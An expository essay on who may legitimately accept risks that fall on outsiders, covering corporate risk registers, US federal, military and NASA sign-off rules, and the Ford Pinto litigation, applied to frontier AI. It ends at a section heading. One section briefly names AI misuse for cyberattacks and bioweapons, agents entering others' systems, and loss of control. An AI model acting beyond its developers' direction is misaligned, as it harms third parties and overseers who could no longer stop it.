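# Who may sign off on accepting an AI risk that falls on third parties

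## What it means to accept a risk, and what changes when others bear it

Risk acceptance is a decision to go ahead with a known risk without reducing it further. Companies routinely accept risks from software flaws, ageing machinery and suppliers that might go bankrupt. Usually a named person approves the decision in writing, and this approval is called the sign-off. The practice developed for losses that the company itself would bear. But frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable level of their time, pose risks that would fall largely on people outside the company developing them. It is an open question whether anyone inside the company can legitimately accept those risks on their behalf.

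### How a firm accepts a risk

The international standard *Risk management* (ISO 31000, 2018) applies to any type of risk in any organisation. It defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", meaning the organisation's own objectives. An organisation following the standard lists its risks, estimates how likely and serious each one is, compares the results with criteria it chose at the start, and then decides what to do.

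A company whose billing system has a security flaw has four basic choices. It can avoid the risk by shutting the system down. It can reduce the risk by repairing the flaw or keeping backups, so that a break-in becomes less likely or does less damage. It can share the risk, typically by buying insurance. Or it can accept the risk and keep running the system, which ISO calls "retaining the risk by informed decision". A company that has never noticed the flaw runs the same risk but hasn't accepted it, because acceptance has to be informed. ISO also lists an option that most four-way schemes leave out, which is taking or increasing a risk to pursue an opportunity.

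Residual risk is the danger left after safeguards are in place. Firms track it in a risk register, a list with one entry for each risk. *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)* (Quinn, Chua and colleagues, 2025), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sets out a template. Each entry lists what could go wrong, its estimated likelihood and impact, the chosen response and its cost, and a risk owner, the person or unit accountable for keeping the risk within the firm's requirements. Accepted risks stay on the list because they can become unacceptable without anyone noticing.

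COSO's *Enterprise Risk Management* (2017) supplies the usual vocabulary for defining how much risk an owner may accept. COSO is a private body funded by five American associations of accountants, auditors and finance executives, and many corporate boards know risk management through its framework. It distinguishes risk appetite, the broad amount of risk an organisation is willing to accept in pursuit of its mission, from risk tolerance, the variation in performance it will accept on a given objective. A retailer's appetite might be "we will take chances to grow online sales, but very few with customer data". Its tolerance might be four hours of website downtime a month. Management proposes the appetite, and the board reviews and challenges it. *ERM and Risk Appetite* (Boultwood and Duncan, 2025) describes the outcome as thresholds approved in advance, so that managers lower down can take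 ordinary decisions without asking each time.

Many firms record the decision on an acceptance form, which describes the risk, explains why further safeguards are not worth their price, and carries a signature and an expiry date, often a year away. When the form expires, the risk's owner must either fix the problem or apply again, since attackers may have become more capable or the fix cheaper. Larger risks need more senior approval, so that whoever signs is senior enough to answer for the loss. A department head might sign for exposures up to $250,000 a year, the finance director for those up to $1 million, and the board for anything larger.

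### A rational acceptance

Suppose the flaw in the billing system has a 10% chance each year of costing the firm $2 million, and a complete fix costs $500,000 a year. The register entry might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Description | Intruder exploits flaw in billing system and halts invoicing |
| Likelihood | 10% a year |
| Impact | $2 million |
| Exposure | $200,000 a year |
| Available fix | $500,000 a year |
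| Response | Accept |
| Owner | Head of billing |
| Status | Accepted, expires in twelve months |

Quinn and colleagues calculate exposure as the total loss multiplied by its probability, which here is 0.10 × $2 million = $200,000. Spending $500,000 a year to remove an average annual loss of $200,000 wastes $300,000 a year. The fix would break even only if the likelihood rose to 25% or the potential loss rose to $5 million.

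The firm can accept the risk even if it expects the loss to happen at some point. If each year's chance is independent of the others, the firm has about a 65% chance of suffering the loss at least once in ten years. But it still expects to save money by accepting the risk, because its losses over the decade would average $2 million and the fix costs $5 million. Accepting the risk would cost more than the fix only if the loss happened in three or more of the ten years, which has about a 7% chance.

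This reasoning doesn't hold for every firm. A firm with $1 million in the bank could not survive a single bad year, so insurance might be sensible even at a premium well above $200,000. COSO's guidance on computer security, *Managing Cyber Risk in a Digital Age*, allows a firm to accept a risk "where the organization can tolerate the outcomes". We assume that the firm in our example can tolerate them.

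The head of billing has calculated the risk correctly, and she also has the right to accept it, because the money at stake belongs to the firm and the firm has authorized her to risk it. Shareholders elect a board, the board agrees a risk appetite with management, and management lets her sign for exposures of this size. If the loss occurs, the firm pays and she has to explain her decision. If they object to the risk, her superior can overrule her, the board can lower the limit on what she can sign for, and shareholders can sell their shares.

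### The same loss, moved onto strangers

Suppose instead that an intruder who exploits the flaw leaves the billing system running and uses it to attack 400 small shops that have never dealt with the firm. Each shop loses $5,000, so the total loss is still $2 million. The likelihood is still 10% a year, and the fix still costs $500,000. No shop could ever trace the attack back to the firm.

The shopkeepers are third parties, people an activity may harm although they neither run it nor have a contract with those who do. The cost to them is an externality, a cost of an activity that falls on people who don't decide on it. The head of billing could have exactly the same form to sign, but almost none of the reasons that justified her signature would still hold.

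She no longer answers to the people who would lose the money. The firm's own exposure is now zero, so it has no financial reason to buy the fix at any price, even though the fix would spare the shops an average of $200,000 a year for $50,000 a year. That would still be true if the potential damage rose from $2 million to $200 million. The firm has also lost a financial reason to estimate the risk carefully, because a careless estimate would eventually have cost it money when it carried the loss.

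The firm also does not own what is at stake. A company may drive its own delivery van until the engine fails, but it may not do the same with a neighbour's van, however good its reasons for wanting to save on maintenance. The head of billing's authority comes ultimately from the shareholders, who can delegate decisions about their own property but not about the shops'.

The shopkeepers also cannot object. They are unlikely to learn that the entry exists, because risk registers are internal documents. A shopkeeper who did find out would have no manager to appeal to and no shares to sell.

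With the original figures, the firm's sum is still right. A $500,000 fix costs more than the $200,000 of average harm it prevents, so somebody who cared only about the total, regardless of whose money it was, would leave the flaw alone in both versions. But the distribution has changed, because the firm saves $500,000 a year and the shops bear the $200,000. Showing that the total comes out well is therefore not enough to show that the firm may impose the harm on the shops, and much of the disagreement over imposed risk, in both philosophy and law, is about what else is needed.

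The general standards add little. Under ISO's definition, the shopkeepers are stakeholders because the firm's decision affects them, and ISO wants firms to consult stakeholders at every step. It lists building "a sense of inclusiveness and ownership among those affected by risk" as one aim of consultation. But ISO uses "consultation" to mean collecting feedback that can shape the decision, which gives the people consulted no veto or right to withhold consent. COSO is narrower still on this point and charges management with "managing risk to the entity". Under either approach, a firm is most likely to count harm to outsiders when that harm could lead to a fine, a lawsuit or a damaged reputation for the firm. ISO does tell firms to consider their obligations, their voluntary commitments and the views of stakeholders as well as economics, so a conscientious firm could follow ISO and repair the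 flaw for the shops' sake. But that would be the firm's choice, and the shops could not enforce the standard against it.

Engineers who work on dangerous products use a different definition. In *Guide 51*, their guide to writing safety standards, ISO and its sister body for electrical standards define risk by the probability and severity of harm to people. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) argues that this definition suits frontier AI better than the one in ISO 31000. It also excludes acceptance and transfer from its definition of risk mitigation, on the ground that neither reduces harm. That is plainly right for the 400 shops, because the signature does not change their chance of losing $5,000.

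### How frontier AI reaches outsiders

The dangers AI developers worry about most resemble the second version of the example, and misuse is the clearest case. Ziosi and colleagues describe a scenario in which criminal groups with moderate resources attack small and medium-sized businesses, using an AI model to collect email addresses, write malicious software and compose convincing messages. The model saves the attackers time and expertise at each step, so they attack and succeed more often. The businesses that lose money need not be customers of the developer. A model that helps someone make biological weapons also endangers third parties, who could live anywhere and who risk death rather than lost revenue.

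AI agents can also cause harm that nobody intends. An agent is a model that carries out tasks by itself, for instance by running programs and using websites. It may enter or alter computer systems belonging to people who never agreed to deal with it. In a loss of control, AI systems would act in ways that their developers could no longer direct or stop. At the extreme, that risk falls on everyone, so there is no longer a distinction between insiders and outsiders.

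The change in who is at risk has also given "threat modelling" a second meaning. Ziosi and colleagues point out that in computer security it traditionally means working out what could threaten a system and the people who depend on it. In frontier AI, it sometimes means working out what the system could do to the rest of society.

These risks are harder to sign off on than the flaw in the billing system for two reasons. First, a firm might estimate a figure like the 10% in the example from past break-ins, but Ziosi and colleagues note that loss of control has no relevant historical data behind it. Second, the flaw already existed when the head of billing found it, whereas a developer that releases a new model creates a new risk. The developer's decision is therefore closer to the option ISO describes as taking a risk to pursue an opportunity. The opportunity is largely the developer's, although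 users and the wider public may also benefit.

### The decision, the criterion and the right to decide

Deciding to accept a risk means applying a risk acceptance criterion, which is a rule or number, fixed beforehand, for how much risk is acceptable. The person who applies the criterion may not be the one who sets it. Ziosi and colleagues report that in American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour, and that the Federal Aviation Administration sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents for the whole industry. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable. An engineer at an aircraft maker may judge whether a design meets the aviation limit, but she has no authority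 to change that limit.

In the billing example, the firm both set the criterion and signed off under it, which was harmless while the firm also bore any losses. Frontier developers also largely write their own criteria. Even an honest and careful reviewer, applying a limit set far too high, will approve risks that nobody exposed to them would have approved.

The power to decide is also separate from the right to decide. Whoever controls the servers has the power to release a model. Company policy can settle which employee may use that power, and ISO wants firms to name risk owners with both "accountability and authority". These rules allocate authority within the firm, but they don't establish that the firm has any authority over risks to strangers. A federal official who accepts a security risk for a US government agency at least acts for a body that answers to the public, while a vice-president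 of a private company needs some other basis for accepting a risk that falls on strangers.

### Four grounds for imposing a risk

Forbidding every risk to others would forbid driving, so some imposed risks must be legitimate. Four grounds could make them so.

Consent is informed, voluntary agreement by the person exposed to the risk. It is the most direct ground for accepting a risk that falls on others, and the hardest to obtain when millions of people are exposed or nobody can say in advance who will be.

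Public authorisation is permission from a body, such as a legislature or licensing agency, that is legally or politically answerable to the people exposed. It lets a community accept a risk that some of its members would refuse.

Compensation is payment to those harmed, or a credible guarantee of it. A firm that owed the 400 shops $2 million after every attack would have its own money at stake, as in the first version of the example, but no payment can make up for a death.

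Benefit justification is the claim that an activity's benefits, to the people exposed to its risk or to the world, make the risk worth taking. Developers can assert this more easily than any other ground for accepting a risk, though it is also the hardest for anyone else to check. Ziosi and colleagues warn that cost-benefit analysis works poorly when uncertainty is high or harms are hard to measure.

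American officials and courts, medical researchers, rocket regulators, physicists and AI companies have all relied on one or more of these grounds to justify exposing strangers to risk, or to rule on others who did. Their cases test how much each ground can justify and whether any of them is sufficient alone.

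## A US federal official who accepts risk for the nation

Before a US federal agency runs a new computer system, a senior official must decide in writing whether the residual risk is acceptable. Agencies call this sign-off an authorisation to operate and the person who gives it the authorising official. The procedure comes from NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018). The White House budget office requires agencies to follow it, although national security systems come under separate authority.

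Most of the procedure is similar to the one in the earlier example of the head of billing. The main difference is that the federal official explicitly accepts risks to outsiders. The decision covers risks to the agency's operations and assets, to individuals, and to "other organizations, and the Nation".

### From security plan to signature

Suppose an agency that pays disability benefits has built a database holding the bank details of three million claimants. The system owner, the official responsible for running the database, first writes a security plan that sets out what protection the system needs and which safeguards are in place or planned. The agency also needs a privacy plan because the database holds personal information.

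An assessor then checks whether each safeguard is in place and works as intended, and grades the severity of any gaps. Suppose the assessor finds that outside contractors can log in with only a password. If the agency later fixes this, the assessor retests and adds the new result to the report without changing the original finding. NIST wants assessors to be impartial, but the authorising official decides how independent they must be, guided by law and policy. The official who will rely on the assessment therefore has some control over how thorough it is.

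The third document is the plan of action and milestones, which lists known weaknesses and how the agency plans to correct them. Here the agency might commit to adding a second login check for contractors within six months. Agencies can have more weaknesses than they have the resources to fix, so they rank them and record why they are not fixing some.

The system owner combines these documents with an executive summary and submits them as an authorisation package. The package serves the same purpose as an entry in a company's risk register but includes far more evidence.

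In the next step, risk determination, the authorising official or a deputy works out how much risk the system poses, together with the agency's senior security officer and, for personal data, its senior privacy official. They consider the agency's risk tolerance. NIST leaves each agency to set its own tolerance and makes the head of the agency responsible for this, so someone senior to the signing official sets the criterion for accepting risk.

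The official can then refuse authorisation, require repairs first, or let the system run under conditions. She might authorise the benefits database for a year but keep contractors out until the second login check works. A deputy may do almost all the preparatory work, but NIST reserves the decision and the signature for the authorising official, stating that acceptance "cannot be delegated to other officials within the organization".

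If a second agency wants to use the database, one of its officials reads the existing package and signs a separate authorisation accepting the risk to that agency's information. This process does not require a signature from the claimants, whose bank details are also at risk.

After the official signs, the agency keeps monitoring the system. She can bring the expiry date forward if she becomes more worried, and an event that pushes the risk above the level she accepted can trigger a new review. If the agency's monitoring is good enough, it may drop the expiry date and have the official reconsider the risk on an agreed schedule, which is called ongoing authorisation.

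### Why a contractor cannot sign

A contractor can't accept the risk of a federal system, even if it operates the system, supplies much of the evidence about its safety, and knows it better than anyone in the agency. For federal agencies, NIST describes the authorising official's role as "an inherent U.S. Government function" and assigns it to government personnel only.

NIST doesn't explain the restriction, and we shouldn't read too much into it. NIST uses the same words to reserve the posts of chief information officer and senior privacy official, so the rule is partly about keeping government work under government control. Still, it means that whoever accepts a risk for the nation holds a public office.

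That office gives the authorising official a basis for signing that the head of billing lacked when the losses fell on the 400 shops. The official works for an agency whose head is accountable for protecting individuals and the nation as well as the agency. The agency's head answers to the president, who answers to voters. Congress can question officials, change the law or cut the agency's budget. An executive order that NIST cites describes the executive branch as running its computers "on behalf of the American people".

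This is a fairly weak form of public authorisation. No claimant voted on the database, and few voters will choose a president based on how an agency manages passwords. Part of the official's authority to accept risk for outsiders also comes from technical guidance. An earlier federal standard made authorising officials responsible for risks to the agency and to individuals, and a later NIST publication added risks to other organisations and the nation.

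The authority is weaker still for people abroad. A foreigner who applies for a visa gives personal details to the US government and would suffer if somebody stole them, but she has no vote and no member of Congress. The same problem would arise if a federal official accepted the risk of a frontier model, because an attacker using the model could harm people in any country.

### When a company copies the form

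Private organisations may adopt NIST's framework voluntarily, and a company could copy nearly all of it, including the independent assessment, the list of unrepaired weaknesses, the expiry date and a signature that no executive may delegate. These requirements are useful because they force the signer to look at the evidence and make it hard for her to claim later that nobody told her.

But the rule that only government personnel may sign applies only to federal agencies. In a company, a vice-president would take the official's place. Her form could still accurately list "other organizations, and the Nation" among those at risk, but that wouldn't give her any authority over them, because her power to sign would still come from the shareholders, as the head of billing's did. Having the chief executive sign instead would make a more senior person responsible, but his or her power to sign would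 also come from the shareholders.

A frontier developer that adopted the whole procedure would therefore have a careful record of its decision but would lack the public authorisation that the federal version depends on. It would need a law giving its signer that authority, or it would have to rely on consent, compensation or the model's benefits to justify the risk.

### The Pentagon asks the users

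NIST's procedure gives the people at risk no separate vote, but the US military gives some of them one when it accepts the hazards of its own weapons, vehicles and other equipment. The Department of Defense's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2012), usually known as MIL-STD-882E, has engineers rate each hazard by the severity and probability of an accident, then use a matrix to convert the two ratings into a risk level.

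Under the Pentagon's 2015 acquisition instruction, the level of risk determines who may accept it. A program manager can accept low and medium risks. Serious risks go to a program executive officer, and high risks go to the component acquisition executive, who is more senior still. The relevant official must accept the risk before anyone is exposed to the hazard, and again if accidents or user feedback show that the risk differs from the original estimate.

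To accept a serious or high risk, the official also needs formal agreement from a representative of the users. AcqNotes' *Element 7 "Accept risk and document"* (2017) reproduces the rule, which also has the representative take part throughout the system's life. If engineers find that a new armoured vehicle's turret could crush a crew member, and the risk is rated serious on the matrix, the program executive officer can't accept it until the users' representative agrees. This requirement is much stronger than the consultation that ISO asks of companies, because the representative can refuse.

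The users' say depends on the probability rating. If engineers judge a potentially catastrophic hazard "improbable", the matrix rates it a medium risk, and the program manager can accept it without the user representative's formal agreement. That may be sensible for a part with a long failure record, but it is much less reassuring when the probability is a guess, because an optimistic guess both lowers the apparent risk and removes the users' power to object.

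The Department of Defense standard defines acceptable risk as risk that the appropriate authority "is willing to accept without additional mitigation". The matrix determines which official's acceptance is required, but neither it nor the definition gives that official criteria for refusing.

The 2012 standard opened with a commitment to protect personnel, equipment, property and the environment. In September 2023, the Pentagon revised it to cover harm to civilians as well. Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, traces the change to a department plan to reduce civilian harm in military operations. The plan called for safety reviews of future weapons to consider features such as aborting a strike after launch or adjusting the size of an explosion. The revised standard mentions civilian harm in its foreword, defines it, and includes preventing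 it among the requirements that engineers must identify.

Civilians may be safer as a result, but none of the changes Hales lists gives them, or anyone appointed to speak for them, a part in accepting the risk. The core of the new definition covers death, injury and damage from military operations "during the conduct of hostilities", so it is a poor fit for a family living beside a test range in peacetime.

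The wording may change again. GlobalSpec's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023) lists the 2023 version as current, but DeLuca and Vega reported in *MIL-STD-882E* (2024) that a Pentagon working group had found 62 gaps in the standard and might draft a successor.

The same working group had looked for a non-government standard to replace MIL-STD-882E. According to Hales, it identified 31 possibilities, found only one worth evaluating in depth, and rejected that one in December 2022. That standard, published by the engineering body SAE International, had a similar step-by-step method for managing hazards. But it gave too little information about who could accept a risk, and it didn't require anyone to approve a risk before people were exposed to it. An organisation could therefore follow a published safety method closely without establishing who had the right to accept a risk.

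### Consent by proxy at NASA

NASA goes further and uses the word "consent". Its *Agency Risk Management Procedural Requirements* (2022), in force until April 2027, makes one named manager, rather than a committee, accountable for each decision to accept a risk. Before accepting a safety risk, the manager has to show that NASA has done everything practical to reduce it.

Specialists known as technical authorities must then agree that the technical case is sound, that the manager has the authority to accept the risk, and that the risk is acceptable. If they disagree, the decision moves up to the next level of management. If they agree, the manager must still report the acceptance one level up, so that somebody can track the total risk NASA has accepted.

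NASA adds a condition when people are at risk. The risk takers' official spokespersons and their chain of supervisors "must formally consent" on their behalf, but the astronaut or pilot doesn't have to sign. This is closer to representation than to consent in the strict sense, and a supervisor may have her own reasons for wanting the flight to go ahead.

Employees have some personal protection. Three months after those requirements took effect, NASA (2022) issued a policy on safety and mission success that lets employees refuse work if they judge its risk of death or serious injury unacceptable. An employee who disagrees with her spokesperson can therefore still decline to take part.

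Someone living under a rocket's flight path has no comparable right. For the general public, NASA names its own head, the Administrator, as the official spokesperson who consents to risks to people and property. This settles who speaks for outsiders, which the Pentagon's standard leaves open, but the Administrator also leads the agency that wants to launch the rocket. In the billing example, this would be like the company appointing its own chief executive to consent for the 400 shops.

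The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the Administrator is a public official who answers to the president. His approval is better understood as public authorisation than as consent, since the people under the flight path may not know about the launch.

The approval can also come from officials below the Administrator. NASA's policy lets the Administrator authorise other senior officials, including the directors of its research and flight centres, to approve exposing the public to harm. Directors have a similar power over risks at or near their own centres, and they too may delegate it. NIST's rule is stricter and doesn't let an authorising official delegate the signature, even to a deputy. NASA's policy also doesn't require a representative's consent where "consent is established by adherence to applicable standards or policy". Residents near a launch site could therefore count as having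 consented because NASA had followed a standard, even if they had never seen it.

| | Federal computer systems | Military equipment | NASA activities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who accepts the risk | Authorising official | Program manager or a more senior official, depending on the risk level | The responsible manager |
| Who else must agree | Nobody, though the official consults the agency's senior risk official | User representative, for serious and high risks | Technical authorities, and spokespersons and supervisors of the people at risk |
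| Who speaks for outsiders | Authorising official | Nobody separately | The Administrator or a delegate |

### Routine signatures and an uninformed public

One objection to all these systems is that signing can become routine. Authorising officials have reasons to say yes. According to NIST, they typically oversee the system's budget or are responsible for the work it supports. An official who refused to authorise the benefits database would delay payments that she might have to answer for. She also sees the evidence mostly through summaries and automated reports, and ongoing authorisation has no expiry date that would force her to start again.

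Organisations can make a risk easier to accept by giving it a lower label. AEDC, a U.S. Air Force test complex, treats what MIL-STD-882E calls a serious risk as medium, so a group or division head can accept it without consulting anyone outside the complex. The commander of the complex can also accept high risks without outside consultation, and two higher-level safety offices learn of the decision up to five working days later.

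This shows that an apparently strict rule about who must sign can depend on a local decision about how to label the risk. It isn't evidence of wrongdoing, since the Pentagon's standard permits tailored matrices if the relevant part of the department formally approves them, and a test site may have good reasons to decide quickly.

Managers sometimes accept risks without describing their decisions that way, for instance when they waive a safety requirement or let a project pass a milestone despite a known problem. NASA partly addresses this by requiring them to justify these decisions as they would any other risk acceptance. Its technical authorities are probably a more useful check than another signature from the same management chain, because the manager can't make the decision if they disagree. In NIST's procedure, the authorising official must consult the agency's senior risk official before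 deciding, but doesn't need that person's agreement.

The other objection is that an official can accept a risk to the public without telling the public. NIST's reporting step informs other officials in the organisation of the decision and of significant weaknesses and risks, but it doesn't include a notice to the people affected. In our example, the agency could follow every step without telling the three million claimants that their bank details are in a database with a known flaw.

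Some of this secrecy is justified, because a public list of unrepaired weaknesses would help attackers. But an agency could withhold the technical details and still publish how many serious weaknesses it had accepted, who had accepted them and for how long. Claimants, journalists and members of Congress could then question these decisions while the agency could still reverse them. If the agency publishes nothing, claimants may learn of a flaw only after a thief has used it, by which time the official who accepted the risk may have moved to another job.

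## Courts and firms that chose to risk harming others: Ford, Atlantic Cement and AI liability

People often don't learn that a company accepted a risk to them until they are harmed. They can then sue, and a court examines the company's decision. The damages it awards affect which risks other companies accept later. A California jury punished Ford for selling a car that it knew could catch fire. New York's highest court let Atlantic Cement keep harming its neighbours as long as it paid them. Lawyers and legislators are now arguing about which rules should apply to AI developers.

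### The Pinto's fuel tank

In May 1972, Lilly Gray's six-month-old Ford Pinto stalled in the middle lane of a California freeway. Another car hit it from behind at 28 to 37 miles per hour, and the Pinto caught fire. Gray died a few days later. Her passenger, 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw, survived with severe burns to his face and body and faced another ten years of surgery. He and Gray's family sued Ford.

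The California Court of Appeal described the Pinto's design in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981). Ford wanted the car to weigh no more than 2,000 pounds and sell for no more than $2,000, and it based more of the engineering on the styling than usual. Because of the styling, Ford put the fuel tank behind the rear axle, with only 9 or 10 inches of space to absorb a collision. When Ford crashed a Pinto into a barrier at 21 miles per hour, a bolt head punctured the tank. A proposed federal rule would have required cars to survive a similar crash at 20 miles per hour without a significant fuel leak.

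The repairs would have cost Ford little. A shield between the tank and the axle housing would have cost $2.35 a car, and a nylon bladder inside the tank between $5.25 and $8. For $15.30 a car, Ford could have added a stronger rear structure, a smooth axle, a better bumper and more crush space. Those changes would have made the tank safe in a collision at 34 to 38 miles per hour with a car the size of the one that hit Gray.

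Ford also had a sign-off procedure. The engineers responsible for each component "signed off" to their supervisors, who signed off to their superiors, and so on up the chain. Two vice-presidents and finally Lee Iacocca, who had conceived the car, then approved it. The crash results went up the same chain. Harley Copp, a former executive in charge of crash testing, testified that top management knew the tank could rupture at low speeds and went ahead to save money. In April 1971, one of the vice-presidents chaired a meeting that discussed a report recommending that Ford delay protective fuel-tank liners until 1976, which would save $10.9 million.

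The people with authority therefore saw the evidence before they approved the car, as such procedures are supposed to ensure. But everyone who signed worked for Ford, and Grimshaw, who had bought nothing from the company, was a third party to the decision.

The appeal court had to read conflicting evidence in favour of the side that won at trial, and some of its account is open to dispute. For example, it said the Pinto's bumper was flimsier than any other American car's. But a prosecution witness in a later criminal case against Ford thought it was about the same as the bumpers on three rival small cars, and said they were all bad (Danley 2005, *Polishing up the Pinto*).

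### Why compensation wasn't enough

The jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.8 million in compensatory damages, which pay for a victim's losses, and $125 million in punitive damages, which punish the defendant and deter others. The trial judge found the punitive award excessive, partly because it was 44 times the compensatory award. He told Grimshaw to accept $3.5 million instead or face a new trial. Grimshaw accepted, and the appeal court later upheld the reduced award.

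Ford argued that punitive damages required intent to injure someone. The California Court of Appeal disagreed, holding that "conscious disregard" of the probability of injury was enough. It added that ordinary compensation might not deter a manufacturer, which could find it more profitable to pay it as a cost of doing business than to fix the defect. Regulators could do little about this, because the maximum federal penalty for a related series of car safety violations was $800,000.

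This is a serious problem for the idea that compensation can justify imposing a risk. A company that pays its victims in full has its own money at stake, but it may still decide to keep paying rather than make its product safer. The California court treated that choice as a wrong in itself when people could be killed or seriously injured.

The reduced award was small for Ford, less than two days' profit at the company's 1976 rate and less than a third of the $10.9 million in savings from delay projected in the 1971 report. The court thought the sum adequate partly because other victims of the same design could also seek punitive damages.

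### The memo about rollovers

Much of what people remember about the Pinto comes from Mother Jones' *Pinto Madness* (1977), a magazine article that blamed the car's fires for at least 500 deaths. In a companion piece, Mother Jones (1977) printed a cost-benefit calculation on preventing fuel leaks from an internal Ford memo.

| | Number | Value or cost of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn deaths prevented | 180 | $200,000 | $36 million |
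| Serious burns prevented | 180 | $67,000 | $12.1 million |
| Burned vehicles prevented | 2,100 | $700 | $1.5 million |
| **All benefits** | | | **$49.5 million** |
| **Changes to cars and light trucks** | 12.5 million | $11 | **$137 million** |

In *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991), the law professor Gary Schwartz corrected the common belief that the memo proved Ford had compared the cost of fixing the Pinto with the cost of paying burn victims, and had chosen to pay. According to a summary of his findings in WardsAuto, a trade publication, the memo was about American vehicles in general, and about rollovers rather than rear-end crashes. Ford wrote it for federal regulators, who themselves put a value on human life, and it did not discuss lawsuits.

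Viscusi (2015), in *Pricing Lives for Corporate and Governmental Risk Decisions*, still repeats the popular version, describing the calculation as Ford's analysis of whether to move the Pinto's fuel tank. Schwartz's correction removes the most notorious piece of evidence against Ford, but the appeal court based its account of management's decision on the crash tests, Copp's testimony and the 1971 report.

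Schwartz also questioned whether the Pinto was unusually deadly. According to his figures, as cited by Danley, its overall death rate in 1975 and 1976 was slightly below the average for cars of its class. In a Ford analysis of rear-end crashes with fire, however, the Pinto's fatality rate was 2.74, about 22% higher than the 2.24 for other small cars. That comparison is rough because the other cars included the Volkswagen Beetle, which has its engine at the back and its fuel tank elsewhere. The Pinto may therefore have been about as safe overall as other small cars but had a more dangerous fuel tank, which Ford knew about.

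### The formula for reasonable care

The law of negligence actually expects people to weigh costs against harm, much as the memo did. The usual statement of the rule comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour and sank while its attendant was ashore. Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the owner should have kept someone aboard. He reasoned that an owner owes a precaution when

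B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm without it, and L the size of the loss. A company that skips a precaution costing less than the harm it would prevent is negligent and must compensate the victims. If the precaution costs more than that, the company has taken reasonable care, and the victims bear their own losses.

Following the rest of an industry is no defence. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) cites a 1932 ruling against a tugboat that lacked a working radio. Most tugs lacked one, but a radio was cheap compared with the cargo lost without it. An AI developer that omitted an inexpensive safeguard might likewise get little help from showing that its rivals omitted it.

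The Hand formula resembles the calculation that the head of billing made, except that it includes everyone's losses. In her case, P × L was $200,000 a year, so she did not owe the 400 shops the $500,000 fix. But she would have owed them a $150,000 fix if one had been available, even though it would have saved her own company nothing. Negligence law can therefore correct part of the externality, provided the victims can find out who harmed them, which the shops in the example could not do.

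The result also depends on the value given to a life. The $200,000 in the Ford memo was close to what courts then awarded for a wrongful death. Viscusi argues that this is the wrong figure because it measures lost earnings and similar costs rather than what people would pay to be safer. Suppose 10,000 people each face a one-in-10,000 chance of death, and each would pay $900 to remove it. Together they would pay $9 million to prevent one expected death, which economists call the value of a statistical life. Viscusi finds a similar average from the extra pay American workers receive for dangerous jobs.

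Adjusted for inflation, $9 million in 2015 is roughly $1.7 million in early-1970s dollars. At that value per life, the benefits in Ford's memo come to about $320 million, more than twice the costs. The benefits would have exceeded the costs at any value above about $690,000 a life. A company can therefore follow the formula and still make a bad decision because it has set too low a value on other people's lives.

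### Why juries punish the weighing

In Grimshaw, the California Court of Appeal condemned Ford for "balancing human lives and limbs against corporate profits". Two weeks before that case went to the jury, the California Supreme Court had ruled that a manufacturer could defend a design by proving that its benefits outweighed its risks. A company would have trouble proving this if it had never weighed the two, but weighing them would create evidence against it.

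Viscusi offers two explanations for the jurors' anger. The first is that an engineer, before any accident, compares the cost of changing millions of cars with a small number of expected deaths, while a jury later sees one person who burned and one part that cost $11. The second is that the written analysis proves the company knew of the danger, which is one of the standard grounds for punitive damages. After a trial over a General Motors fuel tank, jurors who had awarded $101 million in punitive damages repeatedly mentioned in interviews that the company knew.

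Placing a higher value on life in a risk analysis may not protect a company in court. Viscusi, in *Corporate risk analysis*, tested almost 500 people eligible for jury service and found that they imposed heavier penalties on companies that had analysed the risk, even when the analysis was as sound as a regulator's. Using a higher value of life increased the penalties, because his subjects wanted to send a message by exceeding whatever figure the company had used. A juror might award $2 million against a company that valued a life at $1 million, but $10 million against one that valued it at $7 million.

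In *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, MacCoun accepts these results but doubts that they show a simple error. Hindsight bias means overestimating how predictable an event was after learning that it happened. Viscusi told all his subjects about the accident, and he had no evidence that those who read about a risk analysis thought the accident had been more likely than the other subjects did. Those readers may have disagreed with the company on moral grounds.

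That disagreement could be reasonable, because a juror can accept that no car should be infinitely safe and still object when the company chooses the level of danger and keeps the savings while someone else bears the risk of being burned. The Hand formula is a way to determine how much care to take, but it ignores who gains and who loses. This does not justify every large award, since jurors who punish careful analysis more harshly than indifference discourage the analysis.

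The usual economic defence of companies weighing safety against cost also depends on the people at risk being customers. Viscusi argues that informed buyers will then pay for the safety they want and no more. He recognises that this does not work for environmental hazards, which have no market price. It does not work for the businesses that an AI-assisted attacker might harm either, because they buy nothing from the developer and so cannot show through their purchases how much safety they want.

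Punishing companies for analysing risks may have done harm at General Motors, which sold cars with ignition switches that could turn off while the cars were moving. The company eventually attributed 124 deaths to the defect. A recall in 2007 would have cost about $100 million, and Viscusi estimates that preventing those deaths would have been worth about $1.1 billion. He found no sign that anyone at the company compared the two. Employees had instructions not to write words such as "defect", "dangerous" and "safety", and people in meetings would nod in agreement with a safety measure that none of them intended to carry out. Viscusi suspects that earlier verdicts had taught the company not to write risks down. The timing fits, but he has no direct evidence of that motive.

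A plaintiff's lawyer could therefore use a signed form as evidence that a company knew of a danger and accepted it. Viscusi proposes a safe harbour. If a safety measure failed a proper cost-benefit test, the company would not be negligent for omitting it, and plaintiffs could not use the analysis in court. They could use it if the measure passed the test and the company still omitted it. This would encourage honest records, but unless a court could check the company's estimates, the company could use them to avoid liability to the people it harmed.

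Kierans and colleagues are more optimistic about documentation. Drawing on research into the nuclear industry with judges, lawyers and insurers, they argue that thorough records of how a company manages risk can reduce its liability. The two findings are compatible if the records differ in content. Records should help a developer's defence if they show that it found a danger and reduced it, but are likely to hurt if they show that it found a danger and decided the remedy cost too much.

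### What the victims had agreed to

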